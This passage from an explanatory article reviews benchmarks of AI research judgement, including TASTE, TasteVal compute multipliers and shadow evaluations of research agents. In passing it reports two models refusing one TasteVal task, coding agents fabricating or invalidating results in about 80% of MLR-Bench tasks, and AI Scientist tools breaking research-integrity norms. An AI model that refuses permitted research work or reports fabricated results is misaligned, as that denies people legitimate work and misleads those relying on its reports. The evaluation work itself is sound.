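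When the questions were shown, Fable 5 judged pairs much better if the two proposals answered different questions. It got 69% of those 74 pairs right, compared with 31% of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answer the same question. With the question hidden, it got 47% of the same-question pairs right. The 60% for all 92 pairs combines answers given with the questions shown and hidden, so it is not directly comparable with the 69%.

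Random guessing would score around 50% on those 18 pairs, but sixteen of the nineteen models scored lower when they were shown the question, which suggests a shared mistake. The models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they, like the human raters, were told to concentrate on the content of the idea. On same-question pairs, 42% of the models' written justifications rested mainly on how well a proposal answered the question, compared with 5% on the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by 17 points on average, but that is only about three pairs out of 18, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The habit would also matter outside the test, because a working agent normally sees the request it is answering.

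Models could also recognise novelty, which the researchers valued, without favouring it in their own choices. Baig and colleagues asked five models separately which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own. The models' preferences correlated instead with their views of importance (0.56 to 0.83), which hardly matched the researchers' preferences.

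The guidance written for the human raters also helped, raising Fable 5's score from 46% to 60%. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore come from models lacking information about what this group of researchers wants, which is easier to fix than an inability to judge research. Examples of earlier ratings helped less consistently. They raised Kimi K3's score from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%, and the models often used them to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

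### How far to trust noisy labels

When the researchers first scored the proposals alone, those who had not talked to each other agreed on only 53% of their preferences. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident preferences, and to 83% where the scores also differed by at least two points, though the 83% is based on 18 comparisons.

Critics object that the people in TASTE had discussed their answers, while the models they were compared with had not. TASTE's creators reply that letting a model reason for longer is a fairer way to give it more thought than staging a discussion, because a capable model should use the time better. They accept that it would be more exact to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their answers.

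The objection is right about what the 77% means. TASTE doesn't show that a researcher working alone would beat Fable 5, or that discussion would close the gap for models. When Baig and colleagues averaged two partners' original scores, agreement stayed at 57%, so the human discussions must have added information, for instance when one partner had misread a proposal. A discussion between two copies of the same model might add less. Both sides also worked under tight limits, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web.

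A simple model shows how agreement relates to accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each of two researchers independently identifies it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement A is

A = q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = ½ + ½√(2A − 1).

Agreement of 53% then means that each researcher is right 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% means that each is right 87% of the time. Wrong labels also lower a model's measured score. If the labels are 87% accurate, a model that scores 60% is actually right about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, noise in the labels explains only a small part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers.

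The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. All ten researchers came through the same two organisations, and a shared mistaken belief about what works would raise their agreement without making them more accurate. One of them also supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

Some disagreements about proposals have no correct answer. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements came from someone misreading a proposal, which more careful labelling can prevent. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments could settle many of these. But 21% came from people weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and experiments cannot determine the right weights.

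TASTE reduces the noise in its labels by keeping only the pairs on which someone had a firm opinion. This leaves out the close calls, and probably also many of the unpopular ideas that later turn out well, which most need good strategic judgement.

### Citations and journal decisions

Researchers can avoid recruiting raters by using records of what happened to real papers. TastyBench, which Baig and colleagues cite among earlier attempts to measure taste, used 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models. It ranked them by how fast they gathered citations over their first 15 months. Models then saw a short summary of each paper's core idea and chose between papers two at a time. Their choices produced a second ranking to compare with the first.

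Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 only when given each paper's full introduction and methods, which can reveal the results. No human researchers tried the task, so the models' failure may just mean that nobody can predict citations from a summary.

Citations are also a poor measure of how good a decision was. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) points out that citations depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. A model could therefore predict citations well by knowing which authors are famous.

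Gong and colleagues used editors' decisions instead. They took articles published after June 2025 in eight social sciences and reduced each to its research question and theoretical framing. The models had to predict which of four journal tiers had accepted each article. The tiers were equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In management research, eleven leading models averaged 31.1%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 38.8%, which is about as accurate as a typical expert. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% individually and 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties.

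The low average for models is due in large part to the format of the question. Claude Opus 4.6 placed 87% of the articles in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest one. A model can put articles in roughly the right order and still fail if it sets the boundaries between tiers in the wrong places. When Gong and colleagues showed three of the same models two articles at a time, GPT-5.2 chose the one from the higher tier in 78.7% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77.3% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 74.0%. The human experts had similar trouble with the tiers, agreeing moderately on the order of the articles but hardly at all on which tier each belonged to.

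These paired scores are much better than the models' results on TASTE, but there is little sign of progress. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason at length before answering, scored 76.0% on the same pairs. On the four-tier test, GPT-5.5 averaged about 31% across the eight fields, and reasoning did not improve its accuracy.

Fine-tuning made much more difference to accuracy than using newer models did. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on examples of one task, here two to six thousand past articles per field, each labelled with its tier. In management it raised accuracy to between 55.0% and 59.2%, well above the experts' majority vote, and the highest score came from a model with only four billion parameters. The best results in the other fields ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Training three small models for every field took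 72 hours on a single processor and cost about $80 in fees.

The fine-tuned models' confidence was also a useful guide to their accuracy. They averaged 94.6% accuracy across the fields on the tenth of articles where their confidence was highest, whereas GPT-5.5 was severely overconfident. Gong and colleagues suggest using such models to sort submissions and leaving the uncertain ones to human reviewers.

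It is less clear whether these models learned to judge quality. Journals specialise, so a model could learn which topics appear in which journals and predict the tier from the topic alone. Gong and colleagues think surface clues can't explain the results, because models without the extra training scored near chance even though they had probably read about journal rankings. That isn't conclusive, because the extra training may have taught the models to link topics to tiers.

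Their other checks gave mixed results. A model trained only on articles from 2015 to 2020 still got 46.7% on the 2025 articles, so it had learned something that outlasts passing fashions. But GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on management fell from 55.0% in that field to an average of 37.9% in the other seven, so most of its gain did not carry over.

Even a model that predicted editors' decisions perfectly would reproduce their faults. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that such models may copy a documented preference for incremental over novel work. Asimov Press saw the same danger in training on the published record.

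### Which idea worked

Experimental results are a firmer standard than opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods from AI conference papers that had tested both on the same benchmarks. A pair might be two ways to jailbreak a model, which means tricking it into doing something its developers trained it to refuse. The task is to predict which method won on more benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes at least one method that appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

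Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, scored close to 50%. Each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the correct method both times, so random guessing on each answer would score about 25%. A score near 50% can therefore mean that a model guessed consistently, or that it had some real insight but often contradicted itself.

Fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 51.9% to 77%, but raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo's only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it reasons better and knows more recent research. If so, general ability does support this kind of judgement, but it has little effect until the model has had some training on outcomes.

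Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found a similar result with pairs taken from public leaderboards. A fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters judged 77.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Leaderboard entries usually come from different papers, so a method may have won because its developers tuned it better or used a larger model. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing methods only within a paper. The leaderboard test also includes older methods whose results may have been in GPT-5's training data.

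Human experts did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues gave 45 pairs of ideas on language models to 25 researchers who worked on the topics concerned, with five researchers judging each pair. Their majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), against 29 (64.4%) for the fine-tuned system, a difference that luck could produce. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair. Individuals agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, only a little more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

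This result is a reason for caution in interpreting TASTE. If researchers cannot tell which of two methods will work, a model that disagrees with them about a proposal may sometimes be right. But TASTE's raters also weighed how much a project would matter, which a benchmark result does not measure.

Tests based on published results can also overstate a model's judgement. Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the older ones they compare it with, so a model that spots the paper's own contribution will often pick the winner. Wen and colleagues checked their system for such shortcuts and found it about equally accurate whether the newer or the older method won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea did not mislead it. They also had a language model suggest other features that might reveal the answer, and tested 289 of them. On average the system got 81.3%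 right where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser. The system may therefore use some shortcuts, but it keeps most of its accuracy when they point to the loser.

The cleanest test used unpublished ideas. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), each comparing a new idea with a baseline. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 80%, so the result is encouraging but doesn't rule out guessing.

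In all three fine-tuning studies, models learned better from bare answers than from training that made them reason first. Wen and colleagues got 77% from plain labels and 48% from training GPT-4.1 on explanations it had written itself. Bare answers also did better than reasoning for Mule and colleagues (77.1% against 71.35%) and for Gong and colleagues (up to 59.2% against 40.3%). The pattern fits Lee's view that much of an expert's judgement is tacit. Models trained on bare answers can give an agent only limited help, because a verdict without reasons doesn't show how to improve a weak proposal.

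### Proposals that models write themselves

Judging proposals is of little use unless some of them are good. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto published the best-known early study of models as a source of ideas. They recruited more than a hundred researchers in natural-language processing. Some wrote ideas, and others reviewed those ideas alongside a model's without knowing which came from the model. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'.

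A year later the same three researchers published a study in which experts carried out ideas from both sources. Each idea took 103 hours on average to carry out, according to Wen and colleagues, who took their unpublished pairs from this study. Novelty on paper had poorly predicted results, and Mule and colleagues cite the study as evidence that ideas from models frequently fail to bring real improvements.

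Models have improved since then, and TASTE contains newer evidence about the quality of their ideas. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and rounds of selection cut these to three, partly by favouring proposals that resembled human-written ones. Even after this selection, only about one in seven of the 1,071 scores that researchers gave was a 4 or a 5. They gave 130 scores of 4, the level of a research fellow on a good day, and 20 scores of 5, the level of a full-time safety researcher.

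Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare the model's proposals directly with human ones, and each side won about half the time. But the researchers agreed with each other only about half the time. By the formula above, this means each researcher did no better than chance, and raters who choose at random will produce a tie however good or bad the proposals are. Baig and colleagues rightly attribute the result mostly to noise.

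A small trial in December 2025 came closer to real use. The TASTE team generated 40 proposals with an earlier system, chose the two they liked best and entered them, unlabelled, in the selection of projects for Anthropic's fellowship programme. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. Placing 37th against professional researchers is creditable, but people had picked that proposal from the 40, so the trial did not test the model's own judgement of ideas.

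### What the scores imply about judgement

The models tested on TASTE came out between October 2025 and July 2026. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon for Anthropic's models rose from about five hours to at least sixteen. The successive Opus models, from 4.5 to 5, scored 54%, 45%, 49%, 55% and 51% on TASTE. If training that improves coding also improved judgement of proposals by a similar amount, we would expect these scores to rise somewhat. But with only 92 pairs, the difference between two models' scores has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which could easily hide a moderate improvement. The scores are therefore evidence against rapid growth in judgement, but they don't rule out slow growth.

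The fine-tuning results suggest that the weakness is easy to correct wherever a field has recorded which ideas did better. Companies have plenty of such records to train on for questions like "which of these methods will score higher?" These questions call for experimental judgement, because the goal is already fixed. For choosing problems, the available records are mostly citations, editors' decisions and expert ratings, which have all the faults described above. The TASTE paper expresses doubt that training towards one benchmark of this kind would improve judgement on others, because if it did, models would probably be much better already.

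One can convert these accuracies into r, the correlation between grades and true quality in the earlier calculation about a model that grades its own proposals. On the same assumptions, a grader picks the better of two random ideas with probability

p = ½ + arcsin(r) / π.

The 63.6% accuracy on unpublished ideas would correspond to r = 0.41, so the top-graded idea out of 100 would be about one standard deviation better than average. A grader that is wrong more than a third of the time can therefore still prevent a good deal of wasted computing, if ideas are easy to produce and differ in quality.

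Choosing between two finished proposals is a narrow part of strategic judgement. Somebody else has found the candidates, and the test ends before a researcher would have to decide whether to stop. It also excludes small experiments, the usual way to settle doubts about an idea. Wen and colleagues' experts, who could not pick winners from descriptions, might have done much better with a day of computing, and so might the models. TasteVal lets both experts and models experiment before they commit to a choice.

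## Testing experiment design with the coding held fixed

Each of TasteVal's eight tasks is a machine-learning problem, such as choosing training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts, with 40 hours on one H100 to score as high as possible. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing and building each task, and they keep the tasks unpublished so that models can't learn the answers from the web. They chose problems where the best achievable score is far above what an expert reaches within the time limit, so that the tasks can still measure models that outperform experts.

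The model under test plays the Researcher. It reads the task and the data, looks up papers online and describes one experiment at a time in words, but it cannot run code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the numbers. While an experiment runs, the Researcher can watch the training curves, ask a separate model how the Coder is getting on, or cancel the experiment if it looks hopeless. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. GPU time counts only while the GPU is busy, so the Researcher can think between experiments without using it up.

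After each submission, the Researcher sees its score on a validation set. Its final result comes from a separate test set whose scores it never sees, so a solution that scores well on the validation set by chance gains little.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same limits and Coder as the models. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant literature beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline for that task. The twenty models made six attempts at each task.

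### What the fixed Coder separates

When one agent beats another on an ordinary research benchmark, it may have chosen better experiments or just got more of them to run. In TasteVal, every Researcher relies on the same Coder, so differences in the Researchers' own coding skill cannot directly affect their scores. The Coder also isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model.

Two monitoring models keep the Researcher's and Coder's roles separate. One, mentioned earlier, checks the Researcher's descriptions and rejects any that are too vague or that dictate code. Its verdicts matched Jaffe and Sherburn's on all 30 descriptions they used to check it. The other sends back any report in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to try next.

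The scores still depend partly on other skills, such as writing a description that a Coder can follow, which people found harder than models did. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions per expert run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, and three quarters of the experts' rejections were for leaving something out. Rejected descriptions used no GPU time, and the experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten GPU hours, so the rejections probably frustrated the experts more than they lowered their scores. Claude models may also phrase requests in ways that another Claude model follows well. Jaffe and Sherburn cannot rule this out because they used only one Coder in the main experiment, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored higher than the experts on average.

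The monitor also has no reason to block remembered knowledge. A Researcher that has read which learning rate suits a small model can skip several experiments. This saves compute just as good judgement does, so the score does not distinguish recall from judgement.

The split could also understate a model's judgement, because a Researcher that never sees the code may miss clues in it. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 with the split, a difference well within the noise. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs and cost about half as much, but scored its work only half as often. The split therefore doesn't seem to understate judgement, at least for this model. The comparison provides little evidence about whether the split removes coding skill from the score, because the same model wrote the code in both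 conditions.

### From two runs to a multiplier

*TastyBench*, the earlier test based on citations, had already argued that a model with good taste learns more from less computing because it picks the right experiment. TasteVal measures this in computing by comparing a model's run with the expert's on the same task.

The two runs rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. The weaker run counts as having taken its full budget of 40 hours, and the stronger run's time is the hour at which it first reached that score. The multiplier is the expert's hours divided by the model's.

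If the expert finishes ahead and had passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. If the model finishes ahead and had passed the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of these ratios, first over a model's runs on each task and then over the tasks. The geometric mean suits ratios because multipliers of 4 on one task and ¼ on another average out to 1, whereas their ordinary mean is above 2.

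This method can turn small differences in score into large differences in the multiplier. Suppose the expert and the model both stop improving at hour 20 with almost the same score. The model's multiplier is about 0.5 if it scores just below the expert and about 2 if it scores just above. Luck averages out over many runs, but a new model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert, where its predecessor finished slightly behind, still gets a multiplier about four times as high.

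Very weak models need a different reference, because if an expert's first submission already beats everything a model produces in 40 hours, comparing the two doesn't reveal how weak the model is. Once a model passes the expert's best score, only how quickly it reached that score counts. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references (GPT-4, the experts and Opus 5) and compare each model with the one closest to it in release date. They convert the result into human units using models that can be measured against two neighbouring references. Opus 5.5's multiplier comes from a comparison with Opus 5, converted in this way.

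The table shows results for selected models. The last column rescales each final score so that 0 is a deliberately poor solution and 1 is the expert's result, regardless of how much compute the model used.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
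| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.85 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.24–1.11 | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

The experts needed about 7% of o1's computing, or less than three hours, to match what o1 achieved in 40 hours. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard set-up whose interval is entirely above 1. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

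### Why the multiplier grows faster than the scores

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose by a factor of 2.7, while the final score rose only from 1.01 to 1.14. Both figures describe the same runs, but they differ because extra compute brings diminishing returns.

Imagine that each doubling of computing adds 5 points to the expert's score. A model that finishes 5 points ahead has achieved in 40 hours what the expert would need 80 hours to do, so its multiplier is 2. A lead of 10 points would take the expert 160 hours, which makes the multiplier 4. In general, for a lead of L points,

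multiplier = 2^(L/5).

If new models gain 5 points every three months, their scores rise in a straight line while their multipliers double every three months. (TasteVal looks up when the model passed the expert's score and doesn't extrapolate the expert's progress, but the two methods agree if the model's score also rises by 5 points per doubling.)

The published averages follow this pattern fairly closely. If P is the final score relative to the expert's, a rough fit to the table is

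multiplier ≈ 2^((P − 1)/0.15),

which means that a doubling of computing is worth about 15% of the expert's score. The formula gives 0.11 for GPT-5, 0.48 for GPT-5.5 and 1.9 for Opus 5.5, against measured values of 0.12, 0.47 and 2.3. It does worse on some of the weaker models, giving 0.03 for o1 instead of 0.07.

The same formula offers an explanation for the sudden acceleration that Jaffe and Sherburn report. They find that the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores show no significant change of pace and double every 14.6 months throughout (8.4 to 29.8). But if P grows steadily at that rate, the formula implies that the multiplier's doubling time is

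0.15 × 14.6 / (0.69 × P) ≈ 3.2/P months.

That is about 13 months for models at a quarter of the expert's score and about 3 months for models that match the expert. Steady percentage growth in final scores would therefore be enough to produce both measured rates, because the same percentage gain adds more points as scores rise. Models did not necessarily start improving faster in December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn's statistical test doesn't exclude this explanation. It shows that a single straight line fits the logarithm of the multiplier badly, and that two lines, one before GPT-5.2's release and one after, fit much better. But a single line would also fail the test if the trend bent gradually. When they resampled the data, the break fell on GPT-5.2's release in only 48% of cases. The break also appears when they plot the multiplier against Epoch's index of general capability instead of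 the date, but a gradual bend could produce that too.

The multiplier's growth still matters to a laboratory that is short of computing power. If an expert would need twice the GPU time to match a model on a task, using the model halves the GPU time. The saving on other tasks depends on how quickly returns diminish there, and the multipliers for individual tasks within TasteVal often differ by orders of magnitude. The final scores are a more relevant measure of how much better the resulting research is.

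The distinction matters because people have started to use the faster rate in forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark brought his forecast for self-improving AI forward by a year, partly because of TasteVal, according to Exame (2026). By the formula above, the doubling time will stay at three months only while final scores keep rising by about 15% of the expert's score every three months.

### How much rests on a few tasks and experts

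The interval for Opus 5.5, 1.15 to 4.37, is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused to work on one of them. Scoring all the models on the other seven hardly changes the result, with Opus 5.5 at 2.25. Jaffe and Sherburn say they trust the trend more than the figure for any one model, because an unusually hard or easy task tends to shift all the models' scores in the same direction.

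The interval also omits error in the experts' best runs, which the calculation treats as fixed. With 24 experts and eight tasks, each baseline is the best of about three attempts. If experts' scores were normally distributed, the best of three would on average lie 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten 1.54. More experts would therefore have raised the baselines. By the rough formula above, a baseline 15% higher would halve Opus 5.5's multiplier to about 1.15. Exame also notes that the experts may not represent the most experienced researchers.

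Other features of the comparison favour the experts. It compares a model's average run with the best human attempt, although one expert run costs about as much as thirty runs of Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn also did little to tune the software around the models. For a laboratory choosing between an expert and a model for problems like these, the difference in cost may matter more than whether the true multiplier is 1.2 or 2.3.

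Changing the human baseline would move all the recent models by a similar factor, so it would have little effect on their growth rate. However, that rate depends on only eleven models, released within about nine months, during which the multiplier doubled roughly three times. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with different references and different models left out, and the median doubling time always stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. This shows that their analysis choices did not create the trend, but every version uses the same eight tasks.

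### Taste or optimisation of a metric

Even if all these numbers are right, TasteVal may not measure taste. The Researcher gets a score whenever it submits a solution, and its whole job is to improve that score. Much of the difficulty in research comes from having no such score. TasteVal may instead measure how efficiently a model optimises a metric, which one would expect reinforcement learning to teach.

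Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. They list quick, reliable scoring among the reasons their results may overstate what models could do in frontier research. They also attribute progress on TasteVal so far mainly to "shallow and moderate optimization". They give their tasks an average of 7.5 on METR's 16-point scale of task messiness, about twice the figure for METR's original time-horizon tasks. But they acknowledge that the kinds of messiness their tasks lack are among the most important in real research.

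Their analysis of originality supports the sceptics. Fable 5 sorted 540 of the models' final submissions into the four classes described earlier, from Tuned to Invented, and found no Invented ones. A search through about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs found none either. Better runs more often combined known methods in new ways, while weaker runs mostly adjusted the settings of a known recipe. None of the experts' submissions were Invented either, with 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Combining known methods is probably the sensible choice with 40 hours and a score to raise, so the result is better evidence of what the tasks reward than of whether models can invent.

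The best evidence that models can do more than follow a metric comes from four tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote to hide the metric. The Researcher was told that a score existed but not how it was calculated, and it had no validation data or scores. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts could see the metric, so these figures probably understate how the models would compare with people under equal conditions.

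Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5, the newer model, often looked for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score badly. Working out how to measure success is part of strategic judgement, and Opus 5 was better at it here. Opus 5 was also about nine times as efficient as Opus 4.5 without the metric and eight times with it, so hiding the metric lowered efficiency without obviously slowing its growth. With two models and four tasks, that comparison is only suggestive. The models were also still given a fixed problem and judged by a hidden score that somebody else had chosen.

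One might expect models that choose experiments well to be good at predicting the results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 experiments from the main runs. Each model read an experiment's description, along with the earlier experiments in the run and their scores, and predicted the next score. The researchers measured the error relative to how much scores had been changing from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.61, and random variation prevents the error from falling below about 0.21. Models have closed about half of that gap, and their error falls by roughly 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. Their predictions have therefore improved much more gradually than the three-month doubling might suggest, though this error need not change at the same rate as a compute multiplier.

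Models also depart from good human practice. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores vary by chance, but Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had little basis for telling a real improvement from luck. The experts typically changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and usually cancelled only when something had broken. Experts cancelled 5.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5 and 0.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Cancelling saves computing when the early signs are bad, though a high cancellation rate isn't good in itself. Deciding when to cancel is the nearest thing in TasteVal to recognising a dead end.

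Some of these habits change when a model has to think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5 in a version of the software that required it to write 200,000 tokens before it could wait idly for an experiment to finish. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and listed in advance what would make it stop an experiment. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run instead of 1.25. On the six tasks used for this comparison, its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as with ordinary maximum reasoning, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement. The weights were the same in both cases, so at least part of the apparent lack of judgement may be a failure to use what the model already knows.

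Asking which decisions a test covers makes the dispute over the word "taste" easier to handle. In the discussion of *TASTE: Can AI models judge AI safety research proposals?*, one of that benchmark's creators distinguishes taste in easily verified research from taste in research that is hard to verify. TasteVal covers the first kind, in which the best model has probably overtaken a good expert. TASTE covers the second, and unlike a Researcher in TasteVal, a model taking it cannot correct a bad guess with its next experiment.

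Neither test requires models to find a problem worth working on, but a newer one in political science does. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compare models with the published work of a leading political scientist. They report that the newest models design better studies than he did but mostly fail to pick better questions. The comparison covers only one scholar, and the results may not carry over to machine learning. Still, a gap between the two skills in the same models is what one would expect if training brings faster improvement on decisions that can be scored than on those that can't. Hall and Myers describe TasteVal as evidence about AI's ability to direct its own research, but their own results are a good reason not to read it that way, since they found that models can be good at designing studies and still be bad at choosing questions.

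## Testing agents on whole open-ended projects

An agent that designs good experiments can still spend a week on an idea it should have dropped on the first day. In a whole project, each decision depends on earlier ones and the agent often gets no score along the way, so good results on separate tests don't guarantee a good paper. The obvious way to judge a project is to read the resulting paper. Conferences already do this through peer review, and some developers have submitted AI-written papers to see whether reviewers would accept them.

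### Why acceptance by reviewers proves little

The best-known attempt is the AI Scientist, a pipeline from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that comes up with research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*). In 2025 the team submitted three papers by an improved version, AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers did not see who had written the papers. One paper scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Sakana AI calls it the first fully AI-generated paper to pass a rigorous human peer review. Another company, Intology, reported that the main ACL conference on language processing had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped to prepare the manuscript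 and answer the reviewers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that such acceptances reveal little about research ability, partly because reviewers disagree so much. NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

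Together these figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. The second committee would then accept about one in six of the papers that the first rejected. If a developer sends ten papers of that standard to a similar conference, the chance that at least one gets in is

1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 84%.

Papers far below the threshold would do worse than this average. But an AI system can produce more papers cheaply, and a developer can announce an acceptance without mentioning the rejections. Sakana AI's three entries are on record, but other developers don't have to say how many papers they submitted.

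Reviewers also see little of the work behind a paper. NeurIPS asks them to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues examined AI Scientist-v2 and a similar tool, Agent Laboratory, and found that both can break norms of research integrity in ways that are not apparent. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, cites an earlier test, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks. A reviewer with a few hours and only the finished paper could easily miss such problems.

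Rejections are hard to interpret too. AI Scientist-v2 chooses its own research questions. *Into the Unknown* points out that a weak paper from such a system may reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both.

### How a shadow evaluation works

Shadow evaluations avoid several of these problems. An agent works on the question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result as a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings or remember them from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues also report every run, including the pilots, so readers know how many attempts failed.

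Sayash Kapoor, one of the study's leaders, acknowledges that the study did not assess the choice of problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story. The method does test two other parts of strategic judgement, deciding what would count as an answer and knowing when to change course.

The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The question from one paper was whether a language model's personality can be described as a position in a space of traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The agent had to produce a method, show whether the traits could be combined independently, and test the effect on at least one behaviour it had not trained for.

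The other question concerned TabPFN, a model that takes labelled rows of a table as part of its input and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Its accuracy can fall unnoticed when the new rows differ from the labelled ones. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy dropped, but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the correct labels for the new rows and exploit something specific to this type of model.

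Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each run had $3,000 for model use, separate credits for GPUs, a virtual machine and web access. The agent could delegate work to subagents and check its spending and remaining time at any point. The original authors helped set these budgets and worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

The planned limit was 120 hours. Both agents finished with drafts that their own reviewing software rated "Weak Reject" and lists of what they would do with more time, so the team gave them another 24 hours. The team also fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite.

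### What the two agents produced

| Criterion | Personality question | TabPFN question |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had picked five traits by hand, such as formal and cheerful, and the results did not hold up when it expanded the set to ten. It trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words, so the measure was partly circular. Africa still gave the paper 3 out of 4 for originality. He was interested in its finding that training a model to imitate only the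 style of a misbehaving model did not make it misbehave more broadly.

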